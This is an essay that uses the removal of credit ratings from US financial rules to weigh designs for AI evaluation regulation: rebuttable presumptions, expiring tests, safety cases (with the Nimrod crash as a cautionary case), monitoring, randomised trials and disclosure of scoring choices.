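A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, US regulators let financial firms meet some rules by holding assets that approved agencies rated highly. Some of these rules covered capital, the money a firm needs to absorb losses. As Soroushian (2016) explains in *Credit Ratings in Financial Regulation*, some firms then stopped assessing risk themselves, and the agencies gained a reason to inflate ratings. A Moody's executive warned in 1995 that issuers would end up paying for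 "a license from a government". In 2002, regulators cut the capital that banks needed for highly rated securities backed by commercial mortgages. The agencies then upgraded those securities much faster than comparable residential ones, whose capital requirements had not changed.

Credit rating agencies began downgrading mortgage securities en masse in July 2007. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the financial crisis, ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) found 46 references to ratings in its own rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission was still replacing some of its references in June 2023, according to Commissioner Lizarraga (2023). Soroushian describes three kinds of replacement.

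| Replacement | How it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bank decides whether a borrower has "adequate capacity" to repay, and its regulator can reject the decision | Banks gain by overstating quality, and one category for corporate bonds replaced four, so a safer bond earns no benefit |
| Regulator's formula | The bank enters facts such as the share of loans at least 90 days overdue | The formula reacts only after borrowers have missed payments |
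| Another outside assessor | Regulators use country risk classes from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | The OECD says its classes measure something different from a credit rating |

State insurance regulators started a similar reform in 2009, before Dodd-Frank. They hired the investment firm PIMCO, and later its competitor BlackRock, to estimate the losses on mortgage securities. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculate that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for these securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the old system would have required. The mass downgrades would have made the old requirement unusually high, so some reduction was reasonable. But the new system covered expected losses and left insurers exposed to bad outcomes.

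Suppose a bond worth 100 has a 10% chance of losing half its value, so the expected loss is 5. An insurer that has already written the bond down to 95 appears to face no further loss and needs very little capital, but in the bad case it loses another 45. In *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, Hanley and Nikolova (2021) found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities after the reform, which probably helped the market. Insurers could also buy more low-rated ones while saving a lot of capital.

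After regulators removed credit ratings from their rules, they still had to sort bonds by risk, so they adopted other proxies with other weaknesses. An AI regulator that removed every benchmark from its rules would face the same problem.

### Seven designs

The designs below keep the test and limit what it can settle.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who uses it now | How it can fail |
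|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption | A score overrides contrary evidence | Disputes and less certainty | The EU, for its computing threshold | The people with the evidence gain nothing by producing it |
| Expiry date | A test stops separating safe from dangerous | Constant test-building | New York City, for yearly bias audits | No replacement is ready |
| Test the regulator chooses or holds back | Companies pick easy tests or train on the questions | Scarce expert staff | US bank regulators, for some securities | One bad test misleads the whole market |
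| Safety case | Nobody explains how a score bears on a particular use | Months of expert work | Nuclear operators, the British armed forces and lately OpenAI | The argument becomes paperwork |
| Monitoring and incident reports | A test misses what happens in use | Access to records and staff to check them | The EU and California, and US agencies through contracts | Companies decide what to count |
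| Pilot or randomised trial | Nobody knows whether a system improves outcomes | Time, and some exposure to the system | Colorado's labour department, once | The product changes, or the trial never happens |
| Disclosure of choices | Judgements look like technical facts | Time to write and read the reports | Some developers, partially | Companies use stock phrases |

### Who can rebut a presumption

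Other evidence can rebut a presumption only if somebody has that evidence and a reason to use it. The EU's computing threshold meets this condition because the developer that would want to rebut the presumption also knows the most about its model. If a law presumed that a system was safe after passing a test, the company would have no reason to challenge the presumption, and the regulator or patient who wanted to would usually lack the records.

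In the first section's invented example, a system that had passed had a 14% chance of being unsafe, which rose to 44% after one near miss. After a report of a near miss, a rule could suspend the presumption and require the company to show that its system was safe. More than half of the systems affected would be safe, and their makers would still face delays.

American insurance regulators have added something similar for the ratings they still use. According to Insurance Business' *Are insurers taking too many risks?*, they can now override a rating they think misjudges a security.

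A threshold can also trigger scrutiny without deciding anything else, as in a proposal that OpenAI's leaders made on 30 November 2026. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would let developers pass a limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. At the first limit, the main question would be whether the developer could reliably monitor the model.

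OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

Perplexity is P^(-1/N), where P is the probability that the model gives to a whole passage and N is the number of pieces into which it divides the passage. A lower perplexity usually means better prediction. A model that gives each of 1,000 pieces a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A model that gives the same passage the same overall probability but divides it into 500 longer pieces has a perplexity of 16, even though it predicts the passage equally well.

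Developers could fix that problem by agreeing on a passage and a unit. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity could still work as one of several triggers, but it would be a poor way to decide that a model needs no monitoring.

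### Tests that expire and tests companies cannot choose

Staufer and colleagues suggest that every evaluation report should state when its findings go out of date, for example after heavy retraining, a change of components or a move to a new setting. None of the 20 reports they examined did so.

A fixed date is simpler to enforce, but the right interval depends on how fast models improve. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a test whose hardest task is four times longer than the best model can manage would last about nine months, and one whose hardest task is almost six times longer would last a year.

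A rule also has to state what happens if a test expires before a replacement exists. Keeping old passes valid would make the expiry date pointless, while letting every approval lapse would put officials under pressure to extend the old test. The rule could instead require stronger safeguards until a new test exists, much as Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it could no longer rule out a danger.

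Regulators can also take the choice of test away from companies. US bank regulators offer two formulas for certain securities, and a bank has to use the same one for all of them, so it can't pick the more lenient formula each time. An AI regulator could similarly prescribe the benchmark instead of letting each vendor choose its own. It could publish the method but keep the questions secret until it retires the test, then release them so that companies could check whether the regulator had treated them fairly.

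The main drawback is that regulators can come to depend on one test and whoever builds it. By 2015 the insurance regulators relied on BlackRock alone to model mortgage securities, although it also manages investments. Soroushian suggests regularly checking that such a firm keeps its regulatory work separate from its other business. Few organisations can build hard tests of advanced AI, and many of them also work for developers, so an AI regulator would need similar checks.

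### The safety case that missed a fire

A safety case argues that a system is safe in a given use, and its writer has to explain why the evidence supports that conclusion, which a test score alone doesn't do. But the quality of the argument depends on the people who write it, as Britain's Royal Air Force learned after one of its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft crashed in 2006.

In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe aboard Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case, finished 18 months earlier, had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave (2017), who wrote the review, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the safety case left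 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The Nimrod's manufacturers wrote the document without involving the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. Those involved had assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway", so the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", according to the inquiry, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

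Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process but not whether the argument was sound. Many cases were written to prove that an aircraft was safe rather than to find reasons why it might not be. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases.

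A capable author can write a respectable safety case for almost any conclusion, whereas a numerical test at least has a failing score. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write them, with a major role for crews and maintainers, and to keep them short. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, and in 2010 it created a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to a presentation by the Authority (2014). It is still uncertain how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators, and Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found little evidence on the question.

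### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines have several senior managers review each case, and any of them can veto the training run. The managers' performance reviews take the case into account. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not staff or public use of the finished model.

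In November OpenAI reported that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These arrangements avoid some of the Nimrod's problems. The managers who run the training answer for the case, and a veto or an automatic pause has an effect that an unread document does not. But Haddon-Cave wanted to take the work away from the manufacturer, which here is OpenAI. Its managers share the company's interest in keeping up with competitors, while outsiders such as Hugging Face bear some of the risk.

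David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and blamed the company's culture, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He doubts new rules alone would be enough. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Outsiders could better judge that claim if OpenAI published how often a safety case had stopped or changed a training run.

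### Duties that agencies already have

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that the US government already has most of the legal authority it needs to evaluate AI in use. Their opening example is a leading law school that was about to license a new generative AI product. The draft licence forbade any "test or review" of the system, although the school had experts in AI governance. Negotiators had the clause removed at the last minute, which suggests that the vendor may simply have used a standard form.

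A federal agency could hardly have accepted that clause for an important use, because White House guidance requires agencies to test and monitor such systems. But a new administration can withdraw guidance, so Ho and colleagues turn to older, more durable laws.

| Existing duty | Use for AI | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, measure results and report them | Measure how AI affects each programme | The Social Security Administration set a target for faster disability claims but no measure of the accuracy of the automated tools involved |
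| The Evidence Act of 2018 makes agencies list the questions they need answered and plan studies | Presume that high-impact AI is important enough to study | The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024 and mentioned none in its 2025 evaluation plan |
| Purchasing rules provide for prototypes, quality standards and continuing checks | Write pilots and monitoring into contracts | A border agency's system for flagging travellers and cargo beat every target, but no target covered false alarms |

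An agency can also adjust a goal to fit its results. In 2023 the Social Security Administration aimed to process claims in 164 days and took 218. Its goal for 2025 was 215.

Ho and colleagues propose more demanding evaluation as the stakes rise. Every AI project would have performance measures. Contracts for many systems would also include a quality assurance surveillance plan, which sets out how the agency or vendor will check the work after the purchase. The most important systems would go through a pilot or a randomised trial.

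A surveillance plan for a benefits chatbot that normally gets 5% of its answers wrong might have reviewers check a random sample of 400 answers each month and investigate if they find 29 or more errors. If the error rate hasn't changed, chance alone will lead to an investigation in about 3% of months. If it has risen to 8%, the reviewers have about a 74% chance of finding enough errors to investigate in the first month. The agency should draw the sample itself, because a vendor could leave out the hard cases.

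Incident reports can reveal failures that no sample would include, but they are hard to count. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes OpenAI's plan to investigate incidents reported by its automated monitors, staff or users. A fall in reports may mean that fewer incidents occurred or that fewer people looked for them. Europe's on-road emissions tests avoided this problem because an examiner measured every car the same way.

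### What a trial adds

Benchmarks, red teams and audits cannot show whether an AI system caused an improvement, because they have no control group. Stanford researchers worked with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor on a randomised trial of an AI assistant that helped officials establish the facts of benefit claims. The officials who used it liked it and did well compared with past performance, but they were no faster than colleagues without it.

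If claims had taken 60 minutes before the trial and 50 with the assistant, for example, a vendor could have advertised a ten-minute saving. But if the control group had also taken 50 minutes, the assistant would have saved no time. The trial did suggest that officials with the assistant might make more consistent decisions, which may matter more to claimants than speed.

Smaller pilots can reveal disagreements that a score would hide. In a 2025 pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 51 red-teamers and 19 ordinary testers tried seven AI applications, and experts rated the same conversations. For one application, the testers rated the risk of invalid answers at 5.0 out of 10 and the experts rated it at 3.6. For another, the experts rated the risk at 3.5 and the red-teamers at 2.2. Ho and colleagues found no public evidence that the institute was continuing the programme.

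They expect two objections. The first is that evaluation slows innovation. They reply that it makes vendors compete on results and may spread useful tools faster, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence. The second is that AI agents change too much for a trial to be informative. They would monitor the whole workflow over time, including whether the agent recovers from mistakes and refers hard cases to a person. Monitoring would work for benefit claims, but not for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

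### Independence and money

The older laws have often failed because nobody paid for the evaluation work. The US Treasury has more than 100,000 employees and fewer than five full-time evaluation staff. The commission behind the Evidence Act recommended letting agencies set aside a small share of programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left this out of the Act. The Department of Labor's plan for 2023 and 2024 listed 26 evaluation projects, and its 2026 plan lists two.

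Ho and colleagues want agencies to bring in outside experts on temporary assignments. They also propose an independent organisation modelled on MDRC, a non-profit set up in the 1970s to run trials of social programmes, and a fund to pay for the first AI evaluations. A central government office had completed more than 120 evaluations with a small staff since 2015, but it closed under the second Trump administration. An outside fund would be safer from politics, though it would eventually run out of money.

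Proponents of independent auditors cite an experiment with factories in India. The factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. When researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers also checked the auditors' readings, so the experiment does not prove that central payment alone would be enough. It is still the best evidence for proposals to pay AI evaluators from a similar fund, whether they visit a developer or work alongside its staff.

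Congress could also bar vendors from enforcing contract clauses that forbid testing. Vendors are not allowed to stop an agency from sharing test results "internally", and Ho and colleagues want the government to make clear that "internally" includes sharing with independent evaluators working for the agency.

### Publishing the choices behind a score

Staufer and colleagues propose an audit card that would record who carried out an evaluation, what they examined and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Of the 20 reports they reviewed, only three gave any details on how the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and seven described the evaluators' access or resources. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and two about access.

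A complete card can still describe a bad evaluation. Under the researchers' scoring, a report that said there had been no review and justified this would have received full marks for that item. The experts they interviewed said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and mostly read them only for the main points, and that small evaluators may struggle with the extra writing. Audit cards would therefore help most if officials used them to decide which evaluations to examine closely.

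Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that regulators specify which decisions companies must explain. The EU's AI Office would publish a taxonomy, or standard list, of the points in a model's life at which developers make judgements that science cannot settle. Developers would record their decisions and reasons for each point, so that the Office could compare companies.

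One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Safety training can make a model refuse a dangerous task that it is able to do, so this is a cautious choice when a company wants to know what a model can do. But it can change the result considerably. In an invented example, a model completes 90 of 200 tasks, fails 70 and refuses 40. Its success rate is 65% if refusals count as successes and 45% if they count as failures.

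| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 90 / 200 = 45% |
| Leave out | 90 / 160 = 56% |
| Count as successes | 130 / 200 = 65% |

With a threshold of 60%, only the last method would lead to extra safeguards. A reader who saw only the score might not realise that the company had made a choice.

Martino Lena would not tell companies which choice to make, because she thinks the technology changes too fast for fixed standards. Companies could then answer each point with a stock sentence. The AI Office could make this harder by requiring them to publish the score under every reasonable method, which in this example would mean all three scores.
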